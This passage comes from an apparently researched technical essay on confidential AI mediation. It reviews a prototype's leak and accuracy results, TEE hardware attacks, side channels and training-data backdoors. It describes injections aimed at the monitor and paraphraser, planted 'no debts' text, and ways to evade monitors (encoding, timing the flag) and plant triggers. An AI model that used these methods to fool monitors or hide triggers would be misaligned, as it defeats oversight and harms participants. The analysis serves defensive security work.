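Here π is the system prompt, σ_in and σ_M are the signed statements about the inputs and the model, and y is the model's answer. The monitor's verdict and the paraphraser's rewrite each get their own statement, which refers to this one. If anyone swaps the model or alters an input, the fingerprints no longer match.

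All this takes very little time. Computing the fingerprint of the weights takes about a minute when the system starts. After that, hardware signatures add less than 0.2 per cent to the running time, partly because the software combines the participants' fingerprints into one before signing.

The scheme as written can leak private values, though this is easy to repair. If Bob's fortune is stored as a 32-bit number, Alice can hash all 4.3 billion possibilities on a graphics chip in seconds and see which one matches his signed fingerprint. Duddu and He state that the hashes reveal nothing about the private values, but that is true only of inputs nobody could guess, such as a long, unpredictable document. The usual repair is to mix a secret random number into each input before hashing it. Duddu and He mention this step for the combined fingerprint but not for the private inputs.

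The statement σ_inf has a similar weakness because it contains a hash of the answer from before the paraphraser cleans it. Suppose a questioner gets the model to reply with only a protected six-digit code. The paraphraser removes the code, but every participant in a TCME knows the prompt, so the questioner can hash all million possible replies and find the match.

### The results

Duddu and He tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. The table gives the share of outputs that repeated protected text word for word in response to hostile queries.

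| Task | Model | Undefended | After training | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | Ministral | 100% | 18% | 1% |
| | Gemma | 100% | 11% | 1% |
| | OLMo | 57% | 16% | 1% |
| Overlap by meaning | Ministral | 100% | 9% | 2% |
| | Gemma | 99% | 13% | 4% |
| | OLMo | 49% | 9% | 3% |
| Database retrieval | Ministral | 100% | 11% | 1% |
| | Gemma | 99% | 23% | 3% |
| | OLMo | 79% | 3% | 0% |

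If paraphrases and hints also count as leaks, the full system leaked in at most 4 per cent of outputs under these attacks. The figure was at most 5 per cent under "indirect" queries, which ask the model to describe a secret or spell it out.

These are large improvements for open-weight models, but the two layers did not contribute equally. Training sometimes made leaks more common. On innocent questions about documents, Ministral's leak rate went from 1 to 9 per cent. On indirect queries to the database, Gemma's went from 61 to 89 per cent before the filter brought it down to 5. Duddu and He attribute the rise to an unintended interaction between resisting attacks and leaking indirectly. The effect of training also varied widely between runs, so I would not rely on it without the filter.

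The answers stayed about as good as before, with one exception. For documents and databases, the score is token-F1, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "chief financial officer" and the model answers "the financial officer of the company", the scoring drops each "the" and leaves four words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. The score for overlaps uses the same calculation, with categories in place of words.

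| Task | Ministral | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| Overlap by meaning | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Database retrieval | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.69 → 0.67 |

Each cell shows the result for the undefended model, then for the full system. Gemma lost much of its accuracy on overlaps during training, and the paraphraser couldn't restore it. On unrelated multiple-choice questions, the three models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points of accuracy.

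Token-F1 is a crude way to score a mediator's answers. "After 2019" scores 0.5 against a reference of "before 2019", which means the opposite. The scores also show that even without the defense, these small models often gave answers that differed from the reference.

The risk from a 1 per cent leak rate also grows with the number of queries. If each hostile query had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred of them would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one leak. None of the prototype's parts counts queries, so it would need a query limit enforced outside the model.

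### What counted as a secret

The datasets don't mark anything as private, so Duddu and He used Microsoft Presidio, a program that detects personal data, to pick out people, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. Anything Presidio missed was left off the monitor's list, and the tests did not count disclosing it as a leak. Duddu and He therefore call their leak rates a lower bound and say that measuring the gap between these and the true rates would require human labels.

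For a TCME, the choice of categories is probably a bigger problem than the items Presidio missed. Business secrets such as a profit margin fall outside those five categories, so the tests didn't cover them.

Duddu and He also removed every question whose correct answer overlapped with a protected item, which is understandable, since a model can't both give an answer and withhold it. But this means a model could do well on both leaks and accuracy by becoming reluctant to mention any name, place or date, and the tests can't distinguish that from discretion. In real use, "Who signed the contract?" may be a proper question from one participant and an improper one from another, and the tests don't measure whether the system can tell the difference.

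### The guard and the examiner are the same model

String matching can count exact copies, but detecting hints requires a judge model. Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B because it comes from a different family than the three models under test. That is a sensible reason, but Qwen3-8B is also the monitor. If it doesn't recognise a hint as a leak, the monitor lets the hint through, and the judge may then record the answer as clean.

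The judge may have missed some hints in the overlap test. Its leak rates there are identical to the string-matching rates in every condition, even for queries designed to draw out descriptions and encodings. On document questions, by contrast, it found leaks in 49 per cent of undefended Gemma's replies to indirect queries, while string matching found them in 22 per cent. The overlap rates might also match because answers about shared categories leave little room for hints.

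Work on other kinds of attack suggests that automatic judges are less reliable when the model they are judging is under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges of harmful content with 6,642 human labels on replies from models under attack. The judges agree well with people on ordinary replies, but on these their accuracy often fell to near chance, mostly because they counted harmless replies as successful attacks. The study covers harmful content rather than privacy, and it labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged. It gives reason to suspect that the semantic rates may be too high or too low, but it doesn't affect the exact-copy figures in the table above.

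Duddu and He report the monitor's mistakes separately, on 200 records for each combination of task and model. It missed between 1 and 13 real leaks in each combination. It caught 98 per cent of the leaks from Ministral and Gemma on document questions, but only 75 per cent of OLMo's on overlaps. Final leak rates stayed low in that case partly because training had left few leaks to catch.

The test sets were also small, with 100 records each, so a rate of 1 per cent means about one leaked record per run.

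### How hard the attackers tried

Duddu and He made the attackers' task easier in one respect by telling them which items were protected. A real questioner would have to find that out first.

In other respects the attacks were mild. One method fills the prompt with 24 examples of a model giving away secrets (32 for OLMo), all variations on a few originals. The other tries up to three strategies (five for OLMo) from a fixed list: posing as a developer who is debugging, role-playing, asking for an exact transcription, asking hypothetically, and asking for the secret in encoded form. These few attempts adapted far less than the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

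In an appendix, Duddu and He test an attacker who knows about the monitor and looks for queries that make the model leak and also get the leak past the monitor, so that the paraphraser never runs. They conclude that such queries are ineffective against the trained model. It is good that they ran this test, since many developers of defences don't. But they counted only exact copies of the secret as leaks. Such an attacker would naturally have the model translate the secret, describe it or spell it backwards, and string matching would count all of those as failed attacks.

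The test also considers only attempts to evade the paraphraser, but an attacker could try to manipulate it. Both the paraphraser and the monitor read text that the questioner has influenced, so a query might get the first model to include a sentence addressed to the next one, such as a claim that the owner has approved the disclosure. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this weakness where one agent hands its work to another. The design also releases the rewritten answer without sending it back to the monitor.

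### Thirty seconds that give away a flag

An undefended model answers a document question in 2 to 3 seconds. The monitor adds 8.6 seconds, so a clean answer arrives after about 11. The paraphraser runs only on flagged answers and adds another 29.4 seconds, for a total of about 40. Padding keeps the first model's output at a fixed length but doesn't remove this difference in timing, so anyone who times the responses can tell when the monitor has flagged an answer.

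A questioner can use the flag to test guesses, even though the paraphraser has already removed the secret. Suppose the protected item is the date of an operation, and the questioner asks the model to repeat the sentence "The operation took place on 14 March". If the reply takes 40 seconds, the date is probably right, although the model has only repeated the question and disclosed nothing from the document. With ten dates in each query, 37 queries would cover the whole year, and a few more would single out the right date.

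Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, 2023) demonstrated the same principle on filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. A filter has to compare the output with the secret, so its reaction depends on the secret. By watching what such a filter blocked, they could tell almost perfectly whether a given text was in the training data. They used this to extract private cryptographic keys, even keys the model had never memorised.

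The system could hide the delay fairly simply, by running the paraphraser every time or holding every answer for 45 seconds. Clean answers would then take about four times as long, and the prototype would lose one benefit Duddu and He claim for training, that fewer leaks mean fewer slow rewrites. The system would also need to hide the difference in signed statements, because at present only a rewritten answer comes with one from the paraphraser.

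Even then, the questioner would be able to infer the flag from the text. If they ask for ten dates and get nine, the missing date is the secret. The environment therefore has to treat "flagged" as a possible answer and count it against the query budget.

Duddu and He save time by checking several participants' answers in a batch. If the system releases the batch only when every answer is ready, one flagged answer delays all of them. Alice, whose own question was innocent, could then infer from the delay that somebody else's answer contained protected data.

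### A false answer with valid signatures

Every attack in the paper tries to extract private data. The accuracy tests used honest inputs, so they don't show whether a participant can make the system give a false answer.

Nothing in the design is aimed at manipulation through the text of a document. Suppose the owner of a company report hides a line in it telling automated readers that the company has no debts. A questioner asks about debts, and the model answers "none". The monitor finds no protected item and lets the answer through. The signatures are all valid, because the agreed model did produce this output from this document. Latent adversarial training doesn't help either, since it lowers the probability of repeating private text, and "none" isn't private text.

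The protected list gives a dishonest owner another way to mislead. In a regulator's audit, the company could list the name of the database table where it keeps unencrypted passwords, claiming that the name is confidential. If the model mentions the table in its explanation, the paraphraser has instructions to remove the name, and the regulator gets a vaguer answer that looks complete. The participants would have to agree on what may go on the list, so the regulator would need some idea of the company's secrets before the audit starts.

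Duddu and He suggest that their system could also run regulators' audits, interpret ambiguous ballots, and judge the credibility of bidders in an auction. In each case, someone stands to gain more from changing the result than from reading the other side's data.

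## The hardware, the serving software and the weights

The safeguards described so far assume that the TEE works. Duddu and He exclude side-channel attacks on the hardware from their threat model, and most tests of leaks and injections don't examine the machine itself. But when Bob submits his business plan, it passes through a processor, a graphics chip and a serving program before it reaches the model's weights. Any of these can leak the plan or corrupt the verdict, even if the prompt and the output filter are flawless.

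### What Bob checks before he sends anything

Bob first asks for an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes how the hardware produces one. The measuring starts when the machine boots. Each piece of software takes the fingerprint of the next one before starting it, from the firmware up to the serving program. The hardware adds each fingerprint to a register R by

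R_new = Hash(R_old, fingerprint)

Nobody can set the register to a value of their choice, so its final value depends on every piece of software and on the order in which they started. The hardware signs the registers, and Bob's software checks that:

- the signatures lead back to the makers of the processor and the graphics chip;
- the statement contains the nonce Bob just sent;
- the register values match the code he has reviewed;
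- debugging is off, since it would let the machine's owner watch the program run;
- the program isn't an old version with a known security hole.

The signed statement also contains a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE. Bob encrypts his plan with the public key, so the machine's owner can pass the plan on but can't read it.

Matching the registers to reviewed code is the hardest check. Bob can read source code, but the machine runs a compiled file, and whoever compiled it could have added something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, but these are hard to achieve. When the security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, it rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem. At the end of 2025, neither Meta nor Apple had fully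 reproducible builds for their services.

The weights need their own fingerprint. In the Pattern Labs design, the serving program is a general loader that can run many models, so Bob can't tell from the program's signature alone which model judged his plan. With both fingerprints he gets what Allen and colleagues call computational integrity, the assurance that this output came from running this program on this input. They point out that organisations have been suspected of running a different program from the one they claimed. But the fingerprints don't rule out a biased model, such as one that always favours the second plan.

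### Tapping the memory

All of this relies on the signing key staying secret. In autumn 2025, three attacks on the main processor TEEs (Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP) showed that someone who can open the server may be able to get around that protection cheaply.

A processor with a TEE encrypts what it writes to the separate memory chips. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness in this encryption to a choice Intel made when it moved the technology from PCs to servers. To protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, Intel adopted deterministic encryption, which turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled text every time. Someone monitoring the wires between the processor and the memory can't read the text but can see when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out the value from the pattern.

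| Attack | What it targeted | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 memory | under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | under $1,000 | Signing key, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | Signing keys, and a false pass in NVIDIA's attestation |

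All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says an attacker needs only brief access to the motherboard and leaves no trace, and suggests that maintenance staff or a government could get that access. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that neither Battering RAM nor WireTap relies on a software bug.

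TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The machine's owner already has that control, but a thief would have difficulty getting it. Schneier puts the time needed at three minutes, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts it at about 15 minutes, so either way the attack would fit into a maintenance visit.

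The stolen key matters more than any data the attacker reads during the attack. With a key from one fully updated machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign statements for programs that ran outside any TEE. The forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, adds that one forged statement contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. So even if nobody has touched the server Bob meant to use, an attacker could break open another machine of the same type, sign a false statement with its key and receive Bob's plan on an ordinary computer.

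Chuang and colleagues got around the graphics chip's attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran the workload with no protection. A nonce doesn't necessarily prevent this, because whoever runs the fake machine can forward Bob's nonce to the real one.

Judging by its parts list, the prototype is exposed to this attack. Duddu and He used an NVIDIA H100 and an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y, a fifth-generation Intel server processor. Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth and fifth generations and the newer Xeon 6 as the platforms the work covers.

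### "Out of scope"

Neither maker plans to fix the problem in existing chips. Intel repeats in its reply that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same answer to researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham who had reported another physical attack.

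This is a defensible position for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts and wants protection from hackers. It doesn't suit participants who want a TEE because they don't trust the machine's owner. Some operators add their own protection. Meta said its WhatsApp service would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers but didn't dispute that they could extract secrets from the AMD hardware, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). When the attack became public, The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

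Other attacks need no physical access to the hardware. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a malicious hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, could make AMD's security processor read outdated data and so undermine the integrity of a protected program. Makers can sometimes patch flaws, even those outside their threat model. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, for example, records fixes that AMD released in December 2025 for a flaw that takes physical access to exploit. But deterministic memory encryption will stay in today's servers until their owners replace them.

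### Who has the machine

If physical access is enough to break a TEE, participants need to know where the machine is, and attestation doesn't normally show this. The forum post separates three claims that people tend to confuse: that the hardware encrypts and isolates, that a particular program is running, and that a particular operator keeps the machine somewhere safe. Standard attestation from Intel or AMD covers only the first two. The post was written by someone at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, and assesses the three big clouds as follows.

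| Cloud service | What a customer can verify | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, TDX and SEV-SNP machines | A genuine chip running firmware that Google published | A signature placing the machine in a Google data centre |
| Microsoft Azure | A signature placing the machine in Azure | A way to match Microsoft's own software layer to its source code |
| AWS Nitro | One statement, signed by AWS, covering both program and operator | Memory encryption and isolation of the Intel or AMD kind |

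Because of the gap at Google, someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce an attestation that looks the same as Google's. Google was reportedly working on a signature to close the gap. Intel has also published a standard way for operators to sign for the specific processors they control, but the software for it hadn't shipped when the post appeared. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which users accept only a list of individual processors they know are in safe places.

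With such a signature, participants rely on a cloud company's guards, cameras and hiring. That's reasonable for many commercial questions, because a company like Google would lose a great deal if its staff robbed a customer. It is weaker protection when a participant is a government. According to the forum post, US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A letter doesn't decrypt a TEE's memory by itself, but it could force a cloud company to record everything around the TEE, and the post's author speculates that a chip maker could be forced to hand over keys. A foreign company facing a regulator's audit might therefore refuse any machine in the regulator's country.

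Spreading the work over several operators makes false answers easier to detect but leaks more likely. If five operators run the same computation and at least one is honest, a mismatch reveals tampering, provided the software gives repeatable answers. But all five hold Bob's plan, and if each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a breach, the chance that at least one leaks it is almost 10 per cent. So a panel of different models should run in one well-guarded place unless the participants care more about a correct verdict than about secrecy.

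### What the graphics chip protects

Language models run mostly on graphics chips. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism for keeping memory confidential or for ensuring that no data carried over from one use to the next. They concluded that operators would have to isolate the chips externally and switch them off and on between uses.

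The objection about memory is right. Even in confidential mode, the H100 doesn't encrypt the contents of its memory. It does encrypt data on its way to and from the processor, and it blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory. The memory also sits in the same sealed package as the chip, so nobody can insert a circuit board between them as they can with a server's memory modules. TEE.fail got past the H100's protection through the processor's attestation, not by reading the graphics memory.

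The chip's firmware also wipes its memory during a reset between customers. But the chip doesn't reset itself after each answer, so the environment has to trigger the reset, reload the model and check it again. In the prototype, just fingerprinting the weights takes about a minute, so resetting after every use would suit a yearly audit much better than a busy service.

The main documented advance in Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation, is for models too large for one chip. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, protected several chips by assigning a whole connected group to one customer. The Blackwell B300 can divide a group into confidential sets of one, two, four or eight chips while the links between them remain shared. The customer can verify the processor's evidence, the confidential mode, and whether the chips and links are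 ready. These checks do not show whether the memory was erased after the previous answer, and the host still controls the links.

*PAGE404* (2026) shows that information can leak between isolated partitions of a shared NVIDIA Grace Hopper chip through the mechanism that moves data between the processor's memory and the graphics memory. The peer reviewers noted that the attacks did not recover any language model's inputs or outputs. A TCME can avoid this risk by renting the whole machine, which costs more but isn't technically difficult.

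Research on the newest chips has largely been about speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests seven models on eight chips. It takes the security guarantee as given and measures its effect on performance. It explicitly doesn't audit any security property, so Bob can't use the results to judge whether the guarantee holds.

### What the clock gives away

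Even if nobody opens the server, an observer can time the model and measure the size of its messages, and these signals can carry more information than the answer. If a run can take up to ten minutes and Alice can time it to the second, the finishing time can carry log₂ 600, or about 9.2 bits, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no verdict. The leak can be accidental, since a model may reason for longer about a plan with complicated finances. Alice could also cause it deliberately by planting text that makes the model reason at length only if Bob's plan mentions a merger.

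In November 2025, Microsoft researchers demonstrated Whisper Leak, an attack that infers the topic of a chatbot conversation from its encrypted traffic. Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces as they write it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from the traffic of 28 models. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall. When there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each sensitive one, the classifiers for many models still identified 5 to 20 per cent of the sensitive ones without a false alarm. Random padding, sending tokens in groups and adding dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it.

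Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, creates a similar signal. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens that arrived at each step. For each of four versions of the technique, they could identify a user's prompt from a set of 50 more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing.

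A mediating model can avoid most of this, because its participants don't need to watch it write. The environment can hold the finished answer, pad it to a fixed size and release it at a fixed time. Padding a verdict adds almost no overhead, so the main drawback is the wait. If most runs take two minutes and a few take ten, everyone waits ten. Releasing answers only at the third, sixth or tenth minute would shorten the typical wait to three minutes, but the timing could then reveal up to 1.6 bits of information. Any run that exceeds the limit has to count as a failure.

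The machine's owner sees more than the participants do, including power use and memory traffic. Delaying a finished answer doesn't hide when the model finished, because the owner can see the chip go idle. To hide this from the owner, the model has to keep producing tokens until it reaches the limit, as the prototype's model does. If explanations average 100 tokens and the limit is 400, this roughly quadruples the computation needed to write them.

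Shared caches can also leak information. When many prompts begin with the same text, a server can store the model's computation on that text and reuse it, so a prompt that matches cached text gets its first token sooner. If users share the cache, one of them can use this difference to test whether someone else recently sent a particular text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found caches shared between all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. In a TCME with such a cache, Alice could submit guesses at the opening of Bob's plan and time the responses. The environment can safely cache the agreed prompt, which everyone knows, but it has to discard all computation on the participants' data.

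### What it takes to forget

Besides the cache, a copy of Bob's plan could survive in graphics memory, temporary files, error reports or ordinary logs. Bob can't establish that no copy exists by inspecting the machine afterwards, so he has to verify beforehand that the program doesn't make one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want data owners to be able to audit the flow of their data and confirm that it isn't "saved, copied or logged in a way that allows subsequent access". Without that audit, they note, the data owner has to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud provider.

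The encryption keys have to be destroyed too. A machine's owner can record Bob's encrypted message as it arrives and keep it for years. If the TEE generates a new key for each run and destroys it afterwards, the recording is useless unless someone breaks the encryption.

A query budget, by contrast, requires the count of Alice's comparisons to survive every reset. This is difficult on current servers because, as Chuang and colleagues point out, the move to server TEEs removed the protection against replay, in which an attacker restores an old copy of the memory. A count stored on disk is also vulnerable if the disk's owner can restore an earlier copy. It would be safer for Bob to keep the count himself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a key service that releases a decryption key only to a program with the right attestation. If Bob ran such a service for his own data, each comparison would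 need a new key release from him, and he could stop after five.

Apple, Meta and Google already run private AI clouds that aim to be nearly stateless. They process a phone user's request in protected hardware that each company says its own staff can't look into. Apple's is the closest to the TCME proposal's imaginary machine, because Apple takes X-ray and optical images of the circuit boards during manufacture, compares them with reference images and later images a sample of the machines in use. Apple also sends requests through outside relay companies, so an attacker with one compromised machine can't steer a chosen person's request to it. A TCME could get similar protection by picking the machine at random after everyone has committed to taking part.

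In an early version of Meta's service, the attestation contained no nonce from the user, so someone who had extracted a key could have reused an old attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed this after Trail of Bits reported it in an audit. By the end of 2025, Google had published a summary of an outside audit, but no source code.

These services protect one user from one company, but they don't have to protect two users from each other. They also leave open what happens when a company wants to look for misuse. OpenAI has said that its planned private service would detect safety problems automatically, and that only serious cases might reach a small team of human reviewers. This may be a sensible compromise for a chatbot, but in a TCME a report to reviewers would be an extra output that no participant can see and that a hostile participant could trigger on purpose. If Alice's plan contained a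 bomb threat, a reviewer might read the whole session, including Bob's plan. A TCME could screen each submission separately before combining them, so that an alarm exposes only the person who caused it.

### Weights with a hidden trigger

Even if the hardware is secure and the serving software retains no data, the attested weights may contain a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that planting one takes few poisoned documents. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

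About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. A hundred documents did not work reliably. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

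A backdoor that only produces gibberish is harmless, and an output constraint would block it. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to answer NO to an audit question, or that the same number would be enough for much larger models. But if a TCME's model had such a backdoor, a company that knew the trigger could put it in its code, and the model would answer NO while every signature remained valid. The attack requires planning, because the documents have to be online before the model's developer collects its data. Publishing a poisoned copy of a popular open model would be quicker. The prototype's safety training creates another opportunity for an attack, because the participants have to trust whoever trained the add-on.

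Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find such a backdoor, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a scanner that uses two traces poisoning tends to leave. Poisoned models often memorise their poisoned examples, so a tester can get them to repeat fragments, and their internal attention patterns change when the trigger is present. Testers don't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output. A backdoor that produces a plain NO may be harder to recognise, because NO is also a normal answer. A clean scan is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a model has no backdoor.

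### Open box, closed model

Scanners of this kind need access to a model's weights, and the weights of the strongest models are secret. Shumailov and colleagues say that full attestation also requires open weights.

Bob can check some of the system without seeing the weights. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the loader's source code is available for audit, while the model's owner delivers the weights encrypted and a TEE decrypts them. Bob can verify that the loader doesn't save his plan. He can also get a signed fingerprint of the weights, which lets him confirm that the model judging his plan is the same one an evaluator tested last month. Since nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights, Bob mainly loses the chance to scan them and to run his own tests without the owner's involvement.

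The harder problem is where to put the machine. A developer whose weights are worth billions won't want them in a server that someone can break into with $1,000 of equipment. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a RAND report on securing model weights requires TEEs that resist physical attack for the most dangerous models, but Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the protection they offer. So the developer will prefer to keep the machine in its own building, where its staff could attack it and read Bob's plan. Each side has a secret in the machine, and whichever side houses it has an advantage. Housing it with a cloud company that neither side controls is probably the best available compromise.

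Shumailov and colleagues suggest having a public model check code that stays private. This could catch careless mistakes, such as a forgotten line that logs every request. It is much weaker against a dishonest developer, who writes the code the model reads and can plant text in it or disguise a flaw as an ordinary bug. The method also can't find a backdoor in the weights, because they contain no code to read. For the most important concerns, restricting what the code can do works better than inspecting it. If the environment gives the private code no network connection and no disk, the code can't send or save Bob's plan, no matter how it is written.

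Property attestation is more promising for the weights. The hardware runs a test on the model inside a TEE and signs the result together with the model's fingerprint, so outsiders can rely on the result without seeing the model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built PAL*M, a system for large generative models that covers both training and use. It runs on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 and could confirm, for instance, which dataset a developer used to train the prototype's add-on.

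For Alice and Bob, such a system could replace much of their own lab testing. Each could submit a secret set of sample plans, and the TEE would sign the closed model's score on them. The score would come from the same weights that later judge the real plans. But the signature can only confirm properties that someone has written a test for, and a model with a hidden trigger would pass if none of the sample plans contained the trigger. The signature also couldn't be trusted if someone had extracted the signing key with an interposer.

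## What would have to be built and tested before deployment

A signed test result is useful only if the test was good, and a language model that reads private documents is hard to test well. Some designs avoid much of this difficulty by having the model do less. In the most promising one, the model reads only the agreed question and writes a program to answer it. The participants inspect the program, which then runs on their data in a TEE or under multi-party computation.

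### Writing the program first

Shumailov and colleagues mention one version of this, in which their proposed environment outputs a circuit for cryptography to evaluate. Take the two companies that want to count the age ranges they both target. A model that knows only that each will submit a list of five ones and zeros might write:

```
def overlap(a, b):
    return sum(a[i] * b[i] for i in range(5))
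```

The program gives the right answer when both lists contain only 0s and 1s, but the first company can learn its rival's whole list by submitting [1, 2, 4, 8, 16]. Each possible rival list then produces a different total between 0 and 31. A total of 19, for example, can only be 1 + 2 + 16, which means the rival targets the first, second and fifth ranges. To prevent this, the participants need to add a line that rejects any entry other than 0 or 1. A rejection depends only on the list that broke the rule, so it reveals nothing about the other one.

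With that line added, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 valid pairs of lists, and the participants can test all of them in under a second. They could not test a model's reading of business plans this completely.

Text planted in the data can't steer the model either, because the model finishes its work before any data arrive. The model also doesn't have to run inside the TEE, so the participants can use a strong closed model instead of an open-weight one.

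The remaining danger is a flaw in the program, which a participant might cause on purpose through the wording of the question. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a design for relaying requests to language models through TEEs, acknowledges that reviewing source code hinders a malicious author but doesn't rule one out. Short programs are easier to review. The two companies could also each have their own model write a separate version of the program, then compare the results on all 1,024 pairs.

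The second half of this arrangement already exists as a prototype. *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (Kruger and Georg, 2026) describes a system in which data owners seal their data in a common pool and give analysts the right to run one particular piece of open-source code on it. The code runs in a TEE, the analyst gets only the result, and a public blockchain records each use. A language model could write the code, although none does in this system.

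Multi-party computation would remove the need for a TEE, but its programs have to be written so that the sequence of steps doesn't depend on the private data. A loop that stops at the first shared age range would reveal which range that was, so the program has to go through all five ranges and use arithmetic to ignore the later ones.

*SPDZCoder* (Dong and Li, 2025) used language models to translate ordinary Python into code of this kind. Experts wrote rules for restructuring the Python, and the models applied the rules, translated the result and repaired it when test runs failed. Of 313 functions, the models translated 85.9 per cent correctly on the first attempt and 92.0 per cent within two attempts. The best competing method reached 63.6 and 76.4 per cent. Today's models would probably do better. But these tests check whether a function returns the right result, so the unsafe overlap program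 would pass if the tests used only valid lists.

### When the question needs a reader

No such program exists for judging which of two business plans is riskier, because someone has to read the plans. If the program calls a language model to read them, the original problem returns.

An intermediate design, like the forms for business plans, has a model extract facts and leaves the rest to ordinary code. Google uses this design in Recorder, an app for Pixel phones that transcribes recordings. Its developers wanted to know what people record without reading the transcripts. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain how the system works:

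1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy stating which programs may process it.
2. A small Gemma model in a TEE assigns the transcript to a topic, such as reminders or business meetings. The software resets the model after each upload.
3. Ordinary code counts the topics and adds noise to make the totals differentially private. Only these totals leave the TEE.

Text planted in one transcript can change only that transcript's label. The privacy guarantee holds whatever the model does, so even a prompt written to single out one user would not expose that person.

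This appears to be the closest thing to a TCME in regular use by late 2026. Google announced it in October 2025 in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), and a Google engineer presented it again in June 2026 in a talk with the same title (Tandon, 2026). The strength of its guarantee is slightly unclear. The announcement gives a privacy loss of ε = 1 per user, but according to the technical paper, the system protects each upload separately. In that case, someone with ten uploads could face a total loss of ε = 10, which is a much weaker guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover side channels, and it assumes that the chip maker doesn't collude with Google.

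Google's system works because the company only wants totals for many people. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a system that also reports only on many people together, but it uses a model only in the last step. Software first groups conversations and extracts keywords with differential privacy, and the model then writes summaries from the results. Because the model reads only protected material, it can't weaken the protection. Neither system could decide between Alice's plan and Bob's, because that requires information about individuals.

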